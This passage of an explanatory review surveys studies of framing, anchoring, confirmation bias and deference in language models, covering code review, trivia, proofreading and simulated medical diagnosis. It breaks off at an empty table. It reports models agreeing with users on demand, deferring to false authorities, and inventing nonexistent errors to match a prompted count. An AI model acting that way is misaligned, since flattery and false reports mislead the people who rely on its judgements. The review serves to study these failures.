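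The low scores are probably due in large part to the format. The models saw single functions without the surrounding program, were told not to write out their thinking, and could explain their answers in at most ten words. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, so near-chance performance here doesn't mean that models of this generation couldn't find flaws.

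### Which of the changes were reasonable

Some of these prompts gave the models a legitimate reason to change their threshold. For example, the sentence about delays from false alarms concerns the consequences of an error. A 25-point drop in detection seems large for a remark that any engineer would already know, but the prompt didn't quantify the consequences, so there is no correct answer to compare it with. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the task wordings are different requests. A model that lists more problems when asked for violations is at least partly following instructions.

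An earlier verdict or an author's reputation could reasonably change a reviewer's prior. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models went beyond sensible use of this information. They point out that a closer look at benign code would find nothing, so false alarms should not rise, and that a senior author's name does not remove a flaw. These points would be decisive if context could only affect how hard a reviewer looks. But a reviewer can also start from a different prior, which raises detections and false alarms together. A reviewer that learns almost nothing from the code should lean heavily on a report from an apparently competent tool, and the models, unlike the experimenters, did not know that the reports were uninformative.

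That defence doesn't explain every result. GPT 5.2 became less likely to flag code after a report that the code was vulnerable, which would make sense only if such reports were usually wrong. Llama 3.3's detection rate differed by 18 points between the security engineer and the junior developer, but by 46 points between the two contributors described by the speed of their code. It is hard to see why a record of slow code should be stronger evidence about security than a career in security.

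The best evidence of an actual misreading comes from the explanations. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had passed under the neutral prompt and with the junior author, but flagged when the author was a security engineer. Its explanation of the flaw was correct for two functions, partly right for two and clearly wrong for five. In one of the five, the real problem was a check that malformed input could trip, crashing the program. The explanation under the neutral prompt was that the code "Uses pointers to stable elements". With the security engineer as author, it was that the code "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer", meaning a reference to memory that might no longer be valid. GPT 5.2 treated the same pointers as a sign of safety in one run and of danger in the other, much like the two readings of radio silence in the radar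 example.

Even so, the explanation may not show how the model reached its verdict. The required format put the yes-or-no answer first and the explanation last, so GPT 5.2 had already written that the code was vulnerable when it described the pointers. It may have changed its verdict for some other reason and then written a description to match. The description would be better evidence of an altered reading if the model had written it before giving its verdict.

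The effects also depended on the kind of flaw. The gap due to the author's reputation averaged 17.0 points for flaws that a reviewer can find only by following values or memory through a function, such as a possible division by zero, and 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. For earlier verdicts, the average gaps were 16.8 and 10.5 points. This fits the idea that briefings have most influence where the evidence is ambiguous. It fits a moved threshold equally well, because moving a threshold changes the verdict only in cases that were already near it.

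None of these prompts said how reliable the briefing was. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) came closer to a test with a right answer by telling models the base rate, the share of cases in each class. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models, which are trained to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. If a stated base rate triples the prior odds, an ideal observer's final odds should also triple. The base models moved their odds by less than the stated change, and most of the post-trained models moved them by more. So a model can give a briefing too much weight even when the briefing contains a legitimate number. This is an error in using the prior, though, and does not by itself show how the model read the text.

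### Requests to take a side

A briefing can also contain an explicit request. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) compared such requests with statements of opinion alone, using 160 prompts on ten topics ranging from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity and DNA. Every prompt began with a belief, such as that the Second World War was justified, and ended with a yes-or-no question. In half of them, the user also asked the model to focus on reasons that supported the belief or on reasons that challenged it. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

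The prompts came in mirrored pairs, so a model that kept to its own view would give the answer the prompt favoured half the time. When the request was explicit, the models gave that answer more often: 84 per cent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 for GPT-5 Nano, 75 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 73 for Llama 3.3 70B, 68 for Apertus 70B and 59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 75 per cent even on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

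When the user only stated a belief, the figures ranged from 47 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 57 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, and only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano were reliably above 50 per cent. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) likewise reports that open Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Olmo and Llama models tend to reinforce premises in a user's question.

The strong result comes from the models doing what the user asked, like a model that labels a contact hostile under orders. The prompts supplied no evidence that the models could misread, only a request to argue for one side and then a question. The "challenge" prompts make this clearer, because the models tended to argue against the belief that the user had just stated. If the belief had distorted their judgement, they should have tended to argue for it.

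However, a model that obeys may also reinterpret the question. On the triangle question, some models mentioned spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees. This second reading could support the "no" they had been asked to give. The published rates do not separate such cases from plain compliance.

The weak result for stated beliefs may understate their effect. Adas and colleagues counted noncommittal replies as failures to agree with the user, which hides part of the shift in Gemini 3 Pro. It agreed 50.3 per cent of the time, disagreed 42.1 per cent and gave no clear answer in the rest, so it agreed in 54 per cent of its yes-or-no replies. The topics were also poor tests of ambiguity. A model has little reason to rethink gravity because a user doubts it, and a briefing might have more effect on how it reads a radar track that really is ambiguous.

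### Numbers that should not matter

A purer test of unwarranted influence uses plainly irrelevant information. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a random number and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent among people shown 10 and 45 per cent among people shown 65. The number had no bearing on the UN's membership, so neither Bayes' rule nor the consequences of errors can justify the difference.

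Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran similar questions on six small, old models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. For example, a model might be told that a spinner had stopped at 65, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower than 65, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's average answer from its probabilities rather than sampling a single reply. This meant taking the probability the model gave to each answer from 0 to 100 per cent, scaling these to add up to one, and using them to weight the average.

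Across the six models, an anchor of 65 rather than 10 raised the implied answer by a median of 7.17 points. Most individual shifts were upwards, but a few in Llama-2-7B went down. The human difference of 20 points came from one question and was measured differently, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

Measuring probabilities can show an anchor's effect that counting changed answers would miss. A model may give the same top answer with and without an anchor even though its probabilities have moved well towards the anchor, and a slightly harder case could then change its answer. Similarly, a model might still label a contact "unknown" after a hostile briefing while giving "hostile" a higher probability than before.

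Anchoring also affects newer and larger models. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions and tested 11 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to DeepSeek-R1. In 60 of the questions, the anchor was about the topic. For example, the model had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then give a number. In the other 40, an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Between 22 and 61 per cent of questions showed a clear anchoring effect, depending on the model.

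GPT-4o reacted on 37 per cent of the questions with a related anchor and 13 per cent of those with an unrelated one, compared with 33 and 5 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The two tests used different measures, so the gap is only suggestive, and both measures also counted large moves away from the anchor. Still, if larger models are less affected by a number from a slot machine than by a suggestion about the topic, a briefing is likely to influence them more than a random number does.

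### Tracing an anchor through the network

Since researchers can record and replace every internal state of an open model, they can look for the place where an anchor takes effect. A language model processes its input in layers, one after another, and computes a new state for each token at each layer. Activation patching tests which of these states matter:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the anchor, and save its internal states.
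2. Run it again with the information from the anchor corrupted, so that the answer changes.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in one of the saved states, such as that of the anchor's token at layer 5.

If the answer moves back towards the first run's answer, the copied state carried part of the anchor's influence. Repeating the third step for other tokens and layers shows which of them also carry it.

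Huang and colleagues made such a map for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. Restoring the anchor's states made a difference only before the middle layers. They concluded that the effect is shallow and occurs mainly in the early stage where a model combines tokens into meaningful units.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that this does not hold for every model. They studied both components and the connections between them in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. There are too many connections to patch one at a time, so they used attribution patching to estimate the effect of patching each one. This method multiplies how much a signal differs between the anchored prompt and the control by how strongly a small change in that signal would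 affect the final score. The score was the model's preference for the correct answer over the anchor's value. They checked the estimates by keeping only the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run and switching all the others to the anchored run.

The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. The models processed low and high anchors through much the same pathways, with about two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections in common. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, its own top 5 per cent of connections recovered 92 per cent of the difference between the anchored and control prompts, but the top 5 per cent from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 per cent.

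The maps do not support interpreting "early" as a distorted reading and "late" as a changed threshold. The model produces its answer at the last token, so information about the anchor has to travel there from the anchor's tokens. If most of it has moved by the middle layers, restoring the anchor's states after that point will do little, even if the model makes its decision much later.

Where in the prompt a change occurs may be more informative than the layer in which it occurs. In two models with saved copies from each stage of training, Laubrock swapped internal states between stages to see where post-training had changed the judgement of German texts. From the middle layers on, swapping the states at the question and the answer transferred the change, but swapping those at the text did not. In the main comparison, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states also separated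 human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not. A model may therefore represent the evidence well and still answer as if it had misread it.

Those swaps compare stages of training, but the same method could compare briefings. Researchers could run the model with and without the hostile label before the radar log, then copy the states at the log's tokens from the run without the label into the run with it. If the verdict returns to "unknown", the label had changed how the model represented the log. If it stays "hostile", the label was probably acting through some later step.

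### Prompt sensitivity and memorised experiments

Sceptics have two ordinary explanations for these results. Language models often change their answers after trivial rewording, so some of the apparent framing and anchoring might be noise. The classic experiments also appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model might be reproducing the published results from its training data.

All 48 framing gaps in code review had the same sign, whereas noise should produce gaps in both directions about equally. Shahriar and colleagues also repeated the experiment three times on a smaller set of functions with seven of the models, and 37 of 42 gaps remained distinguishable from zero. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made little difference. The size of an effect is much less certain than its existence. Llama 4 Maverick's framing gap was 36 points with one wording and 15 with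 the other, and Mistral Small 3's reaction to an earlier verdict changed direction between wordings. Some of the effect came simply from adding a sentence. Naming either the security engineer or the junior developer raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate in C and C++ from 73 to about 83 per cent, so an experiment that compared only one author with the neutral control would have appeared to show a bias about that author.

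Owusu and colleagues dealt with this problem most directly. Their control kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs that took up the same number of tokens, so the prompts had the same length and layout. They also shuffled the nine answer options, because models can favour a particular letter or position. On average, all four models' answers still shifted down after a low anchor and up after a high one. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers shifted most, by 14 and 20 per cent of the range of options respectively.

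Valencia-Clavijo guarded against memorisation by leaving the original question about African countries out of the totals and using other groups of countries and pairs of numbers. These variants closely resemble the famous question, so a model that had learned the general pattern could still imitate it. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, which makes recall of a stored answer less likely but probably makes anchoring stronger. Earlier work by two of the pathway study's authors found that models with low confidence are easier to anchor, even when they are right. None of this applies to the code experiments in the same way, because no well-known psychology result covers how a model should judge a particular C function after hearing about its author.

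### From a number to a briefing

A random number is a useful substitute for a briefing in one respect, because it shows that words irrelevant to a question can still shift the answer. A briefing can't show this as clearly, because its source might be reliable and its framing therefore relevant. The word "hostile" might also work partly as a number does, by making an answer more available simply because the word has just appeared in the prompt.

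The comparison is poor in other respects. The anchoring questions mostly ask a model to recall or guess a fact, so there is no radar log or block of code to misread. The answers also lie on a scale, where a small influence produces a small shift, while a classifier often has only two labels. When Owusu and colleagues cut the number of options from nine to two, the share of questions on which the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved towards both anchors fell from 66 to 2 per cent. The change hardly affected the base Llama model. A result about numerical estimates may therefore not carry over to a choice between "hostile" and "civilian", even within the same model.

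In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) used a number that was a claim about the evidence itself. Six models proofread 123 short passages. Some prompts gave an exact but false count of the errors in the passage, either two too high or two too low. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high count than when given the low one, which was four lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted, though they reported too few errors under every prompt.

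Telling the models the true number of errors made their totals much more accurate but barely improved their corrections. On 83 of the passages, a score for the count rose by an average of 0.22, while a score for the edits rose by 0.04. As in code review, the briefing changed how many errors the models reported far more than how well they found them.

One passage contained four errors. Without a hint, GPT-4o found only one, "theirselves". When the prompt gave the number of errors as six, the model repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Reporting those spaces misstates the text the model was given, which no prior or threshold can justify. But the prompt also included an instruction to find exactly six errors, and Yang notes that the design cannot separate anchoring from following instructions or copying the number.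 A fairer test would present the count as a colleague's estimate and request only errors that the model can quote from the passage. If GPT-4o still reported the nonexistent spaces, an instruction to find six errors could no longer explain them.

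## Confirmation bias: resistance to evidence against an early belief

The false count that led GPT-4o to invent errors came from the prompt. The early belief can also come from the model itself, when it gives an answer and then sees evidence that the answer is wrong. Confirmation bias means accepting, seeking or favouring evidence for a belief one already holds over evidence against it, and it covers several faults. A model might dismiss an opposing fact that it would have accepted if it had held the opposite view, which is distorted reading. It might read the fact correctly and still keep its answer. Or it might ask only questions whose answers are likely to suit its belief, so that it never gets opposing evidence to misread.

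### One new fact at a time

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built a program that generates conversations in which the right answer can change. They are based on default rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions, as "birds fly" allows for penguins. A model that remembered facts about penguins could answer without any reasoning, so the objects have invented names such as Kitylu and Zibber. The program works as follows:

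1. It draws a network of links. This is either a chain of properties, each of which generally implies the next, or a hierarchy of categories that pass properties down to their members.
2. It fills the network with invented names and ordinary properties, and turns each link into a sentence.
3. It gives the model some background rules and asks whether an object has a certain property.
4. It adds one new fact per turn and repeats the question. The model must answer with a single word: "yes", "no" or "unknown".
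5. An algorithm works out the correct answer at each turn from the facts revealed so far, letting specific facts override general ones.

In the property chains, the model also has to label each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

If tools are generally made of titanium, titanium objects generally resist rust, and the Zibber is a tool, then by default the Zibber resists rust.

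| New fact | Correct answer | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium | Yes | Strengthens it |
| The Zibber is red | Yes | None |
| The Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium | No | Weakens it |

The main test had 900 conversations, a third about property chains and the rest about hierarchies. Sadhu and colleagues ran nine models. They ran one of these, Qwen3-32B, both with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

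The measure of confirmation bias uses turns where the model's previous answer was "yes". The bias gap is the model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after defeating ones. A model that answered "yes" throughout the Zibber conversation would be right about the titanium and wrong about the exception, giving a gap of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Chains: correct after support / defeat | Hierarchies: correct after support / defeat |
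|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% / 3.5% | 95.8% / 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% / 20.3% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% / 30.7% | 91.8% / 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% / 87.3% | 97.3% / 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% / 90.7% | 93.5% / 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95.4% / 96.1% | 97.1% / 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0% / 86.8% | 85.4% / 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97.8% / 38.1% | 74.1% / 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% / 14.9% | 89.9% / 53.5% |
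| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% / 54.9% | 73.8% / 25.5% |

Of these 20 combinations of model and task, 19 allowed a statistical test, and 17 of those showed a significant gap. One of the 17 is Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose 0.8-point gap is too small to matter. Without thinking, the same model had a gap of 67 points. But reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons first and had a gap of 67 points on the chains.

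Some models labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion and still got the verdict wrong. GPT-5-mini gave the right label to 95 per cent of the defeating facts in the chains but reached the right verdict after only 20 per cent of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues first took this to mean that such models understand the evidence but fail to act on it.

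The researchers then tested whether the order of the questions mattered. Normally the model gave its verdict before it labelled the fact. When the label came first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97 to 26 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80 to 41 per cent. So the accurate labels had depended partly on the verdict given just before them. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew in all six models that took the reversed test. Those six did not include GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the two models that had most clearly given correct labels alongside wrong verdicts.

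### What else could produce the gap

After a model says "yes", repeating that answer will be correct if the next fact supports it and wrong if the next fact defeats it. A model that ignored every new fact would therefore have the largest possible bias gap because of inertia, not because it favoured one kind of evidence.

Graded answers could distinguish a biased model from an inert one. Suppose a model gives the Zibber a 70 per cent chance of resisting rust, then receives either a fact that should double the odds or one that should halve them. A correct reasoner would move to 82 or 54 per cent, respectively. An inert model would stay at 70 in both cases, while a biased one might rise to 82 but fall only to 65. If the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", both models will probably answer "yes" each time.

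Other results in the study show that the models don't always stick to their first answer. GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict after 71 per cent of the defeating facts in the hierarchies, which required it to change its answer. Random switching doesn't explain the results, at least for most models. When a fact concerned an unrelated branch of a hierarchy, GPT-5.1 switched to a wrong answer only about 1 per cent of the time, although Llama 3.1 8B did so about a third of the time. The models also respond to negative statements. After a conclusion in the chains had been defeated, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 84 per cent of further negative-sounding facts as weakening it, though they no longer made any difference.

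The remaining explanations are a partial reluctance to change or a general leaning towards the word "yes". Cases where a model has answered "no" and is then given a supporting fact can distinguish them, because a leaning towards "yes" would help it switch, while reluctance would hold it back. Sadhu and colleagues left this combination out of their analysis.

Another problem is that when the correct answer is "no", a model that moves from "yes" to "unknown" gets the same score as one that stays at "yes". "Unknown" is a fairly sensible answer in the Zibber conversation, since an exception to the titanium rule might resist rust for some other reason. The instructions for the hierarchies explained when to answer "no", but those for the chains did not. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7 per cent of defeating facts in the hierarchies but only 20.3 per cent in the chains.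 Sadhu and colleagues suggest instead that the chains give a prior belief more opportunities to take hold, because they include conflicting sources and misleading distractors. But in chains where the correct answer changed between the first turn and the last, GPT-5-mini ended on its original, now wrong answer only 2 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with persistence in answering "yes". GPT-5.1 did so 43 per cent of the time and is a better candidate for real persistence.

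The study gives little sign that the models misread the new facts. The question about strengthening and weakening comes closest to testing how a model reads the evidence. If an earlier "yes" distorted that reading, models should recognise strengthening evidence more reliably than weakening evidence. When this question came first, four of the six models recognised weakening evidence more reliably. However, their accuracy was mostly close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three labels, so this is weak evidence either way.

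The test also differs from a briefing in two ways. First, its facts are meant to be decisive, which makes errors easy to score but leaves out evidence that two careful readers could interpret differently. Second, the belief being challenged is the model's own previous answer, which was often correct when the model gave it. Someone else's claim might influence the model more or less than its own answer does.

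### When the starting belief predicts the change

Bayes' rule provides a test that works with graded beliefs. Before the evidence arrives, the belief a good reasoner expects to hold after seeing it, averaged over the possible results, must equal its present belief. If it could foresee an average rise, it should already have raised its estimate. In the radar example, one contact in ten is hostile, and 60 per cent of hostile contacts and 30 per cent of airliners leave both calls unanswered. This means 33 per cent of all contacts stay silent, and silence raises the probability of "hostile" from 10 to 18 per cent. The other 67 per cent reply, which lowers the probability to 6 per cent. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two probabilities average 10 per cent, the same as before the calls.

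Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He and colleagues turned it into a measure, the Martingale Score, by fitting a straight line through many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The score is the slope, β₁, which equals the covariance of the change and the starting belief divided by the variance of the starting belief. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero, and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to go up and low ones down, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80 per cent will on average move 6 points further upwards than one that starts at 20 per cent.

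The study measured this in six models, all old by late 2026: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and a machine learning conference, for which the models had to predict from abstracts and reviews whether papers were accepted. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average scores per reasoning step were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained specifically to reason at length, was the least entrenched. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the scores differed reliably from zero.

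On forecasting questions, more entrenched models tended to make worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. On their fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a model with no entrenchment scores slightly below 0.25, and a model with a Martingale Score of 0.04 scores above it. They did not establish the same link for the conference papers, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions.

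A positive slope can also arise without bias, if a model is too cautious at first and then weighs all the evidence correctly. When the evidence supports 80 per cent, such a model might start at 65 and end at 80. When the evidence supports 20 per cent, it might start at 35 and end at 20. The starting beliefs differ by 30 points and so do the changes (up 15 and down 15), which gives a slope of 1, ten times a typical score in the study. This model does break the martingale property, because its starting belief predicts how its belief will change, but the fault is in its opening estimate and not in how it treats the evidence. The forecasting results count somewhat against this explanation, because higher scores went with worse predictions, and there is no obvious reason for that if models were merely becoming less cautious.

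In one condition, He and colleagues told the models to argue only for their existing belief and never to mention the other side. This should strongly entrench the belief, and it did raise most of the forecasting scores. But all three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning also occurred under this instruction, on the conference papers. One possible reason is that a belief already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to become more extreme.

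The belief ratings also came from GPT-4o rather than from the reasoning model itself. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. Its instructions asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the ratings measure how far the text would convince GPT-4o, which may differ from what the reasoning model would have said. GPT-4o could also see the whole chain when it rated the early steps. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with GPT-4o's. This suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary, but one-sided text can convince human readers too. Random error in the ratings is less of a concern, because if GPT-4o overrates an opening belief by chance, its later ratings will tend to fall, which makes the slope more negative.

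The models in this study mostly received no new evidence as they reasoned. The score therefore shows that their arguments tended to move towards the belief they started with, which is a reason to care what starting belief a briefing gives them. It doesn't show how they would interpret new evidence, such as a surprising radar track, that arrived halfway through.

### Tests that could prove the belief wrong

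So far, the model has been given its evidence. A model that chooses what to look at can keep a belief without misreading anything, by looking only for evidence that fits it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason found this pattern in people. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to propose other sets of three, and he said "yes" or "no" to each. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many participants formed a narrower guess and kept proposing sets that fitted it, so they kept hearing "yes".

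In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this game 80 times with each language model they tested. Each game started with three numbers that fitted the hidden rule and three other possible rules. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers, and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The researchers measured bias by dividing the number of proposals that broke the model's current guess by the number that fitted it.

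One game began with 89, 67, 2. These numbers are all prime and all positive, among other things. Suppose the model guesses "all prime" and the hidden rule is "all positive". It could propose sets of primes, such as 97, 73, 67, for all 45 rounds and get "yes" every time. A "yes" to 90, 68, 4, which are not prime, would show that its guess is wrong.

The "yes" to 97, 73, 67 was certain under both "all prime" and "all positive", so it should leave their relative odds unchanged. A model that became more confident in "all prime" relative to "all positive" after hearing it would be misreading the result as well as choosing a poor test. Jhaveri and colleagues measured only the choice of tests.

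All eleven configurations they tested preferred proposals that fitted their guess.

| Model | Games solved | Proposals breaking the guess, per proposal fitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, without / with thinking | 33% / 41% | 0.50 / 0.14 |
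| Qwen3-14B, without / with thinking | 23% / 34% | 0.72 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, without / with thinking | 6% / 21% | 0.35 / 0.15 |

In Wason's study, people who got the rule right at their first attempt averaged 1.79 on the same measure, and those who got it wrong averaged 0.24. Language models with a higher ratio also generally solved more games, and prompts that encouraged opposing tests raised the average success rate of the six thinking configurations from 42 to 56 per cent.

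In Qwen3, however, thinking mode raised the number of solved games at all three sizes while making the choice of tests much more one-sided. With thinking, Qwen3-32B proposed numbers that did not fit its guess only about one time in eight. A model can evidently make up for poor tests by thinking harder about the results or by starting with better guesses.

Proposing numbers that fit the guess is also not always a mistake, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. It fails when the hidden rule is broader than the guess. But if the model had guessed "all positive" when the rule was "all prime", proposing 90, 68, 4 would have got a "no" and refuted the guess. Most of the hidden rules were broad, but the test set also included narrow ones such as "all cube numbers", and no single ratio is best in every game.

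### The disease that comes first

A medical consultation has the same structure, except that the first clue comes from the patient. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had language models play a doctor who questions a simulated patient with one or more diseases. The model gets a list of possible diagnoses and an opening complaint, can ask up to 20 questions, and then names every disease it diagnoses. The researchers tell it that the patient may have more than one disease and that it should not stop investigating after finding the first.

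To test for an effect of order, they created 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. Each patient went through two consultations. One opened with a complaint that fitted the first disease, plus two findings that pointed to that disease and not to the second. The other opened with the equivalent information for the second disease. The patient's record was otherwise identical, so a difference between the two consultations can't be due to one disease being rarer or harder to recognise.

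GPT-5.6 named the disease from the opening in 65 per cent of consultations and the other disease in 32 per cent. Its final answer contained only the opening disease in 47 per cent of consultations, both diseases in 17 per cent, only the other disease in 15 per cent, and neither in 21 per cent. The difference was smaller for Gemma 4, at 58 per cent against 41 per cent. GPT-5.6 is much newer than most models in the other confirmation bias studies here, so this weakness had not disappeared by that generation.

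Based on the opening alone, the model is right to favour a disease that fits all three findings over one that fits at most the first complaint. It goes wrong later, when it could gather evidence to balance the comparison but mostly doesn't. In the benchmark's ordinary consultations, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven of the 20 questions it was allowed.

Other results suggest that a patient's opening complaint steers the questions a model asks. Kesmen and colleagues examined 216 ordinary consultations in which four open models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) acted as the doctor and the patient had a second disease as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. After each answer, a fresh call to a model, which was not shown the doctor's suspicions, read the transcript and listed the diagnoses it supported. The disease behind the opening complaint was listed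 8 percentage points more often than the other at the start, and 16 points more often by the time the doctor stopped. It first appeared after a median of four questions, compared with eleven for the other disease, which never appeared in 46 per cent of consultations. The 16-point difference has a wide margin of error, from 2 to 29 points, so the widening is less certain than the gap itself. But the widening fits the results of the number game, in which the model's guess also shapes what it asks next. An agent that runs for hundreds of steps would have many more chances to collect evidence unevenly in this way.

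Gathering better evidence would not prevent every missed diagnosis. Even with the complete records of patients with two respiratory diseases, GPT-5.6 found only 78 per cent of the diseases, whereas a simple statistical classifier trained on similar records found 94 per cent. This doesn't show that the opening distorted how GPT-5.6 interpreted the record, since a model can misread a record without being biased towards whatever came first. Testing for that bias would require giving the model the same complete record twice and changing only which disease's findings came at the top.

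In a further experiment on 97 patients, Kesmen and colleagues kept the first finding the same and changed the next two from symptoms of the opening disease alone to symptoms that both diseases cause. GPT-5.6 then named the other disease in 51 per cent of consultations instead of 37, and named the opening disease about as often as before. This favours a milder explanation than resistance to evidence, because the model named the other disease more often when the symptoms pointed to it. However, the share of consultations in which it named both diseases rose only from 27 to 32 per cent, which could be chance, so in many cases the other disease may have replaced the opening one instead of being added to it.

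## Deference: how the source and direction of a claim change its pull

In those consultations, the patient's symptoms suggested the first disease. Often a person or a program suggests a conclusion instead, as when a colleague offers an opinion, a patient arrives with a diagnosis from the internet, or a scanning tool reports on a piece of code. Deference means adopting such a claim because of who or what made it, without checking it against the evidence. How far models defer depends on the source and, at least in code review, on whether the claim is reassuring or alarming.

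### Deference and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement with the user, but a model can also defer to a source the user never mentioned, such as a web page returned by a search. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the two using trivia questions. They asked each question once without a hint and again with a note in which either a "verified source" or the user endorsed a wrong answer. The user claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure".

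The source's note flipped 45 to 88 per cent of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models: GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 26B, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers with either note than without one. Most of the others followed the source more than the user, though OLMo-2 followed both about equally. A hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips in all five open models.

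A verified source has better credentials than a user who is pretty sure, so this gap alone doesn't show that models treat users and sources differently. Kumar and Chopra found better evidence inside the open models. They measured how each kind of note changed a model's internal state on average, which gave one "direction" for the source and another for the user, and then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. OLMo-3.1 was less clear, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did. Still, training a model to defer less to users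 may leave its deference to documents and tools largely intact.

Some deference is desirable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) starts from the clear cases, in which a model should reject a user's plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction. For claims in between, the right weight depends on the stakes and on the role people want the model to play. A model may also agree with a statement regardless of who made it. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) measured this tendency separately from the pull of the other speaker's position.

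### The same wrong diagnosis from clinicians and neighbours

In the trivia experiment, the model had only its memory to rely on. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models the full clinical findings before any advice. It used 1,035 cases from five medical datasets and revealed each case over several turns. The model then named a diagnosis in its own words or abstained. After that, it received advice naming a wrong disease, attributed either to several experienced clinicians or to several neighbours with no medical training. The wrong disease was the same in both versions of a case. The model could then change its diagnosis, keep it or abstain.

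| Model | Correct with no advice | After neighbours' wrong advice | After clinicians' wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
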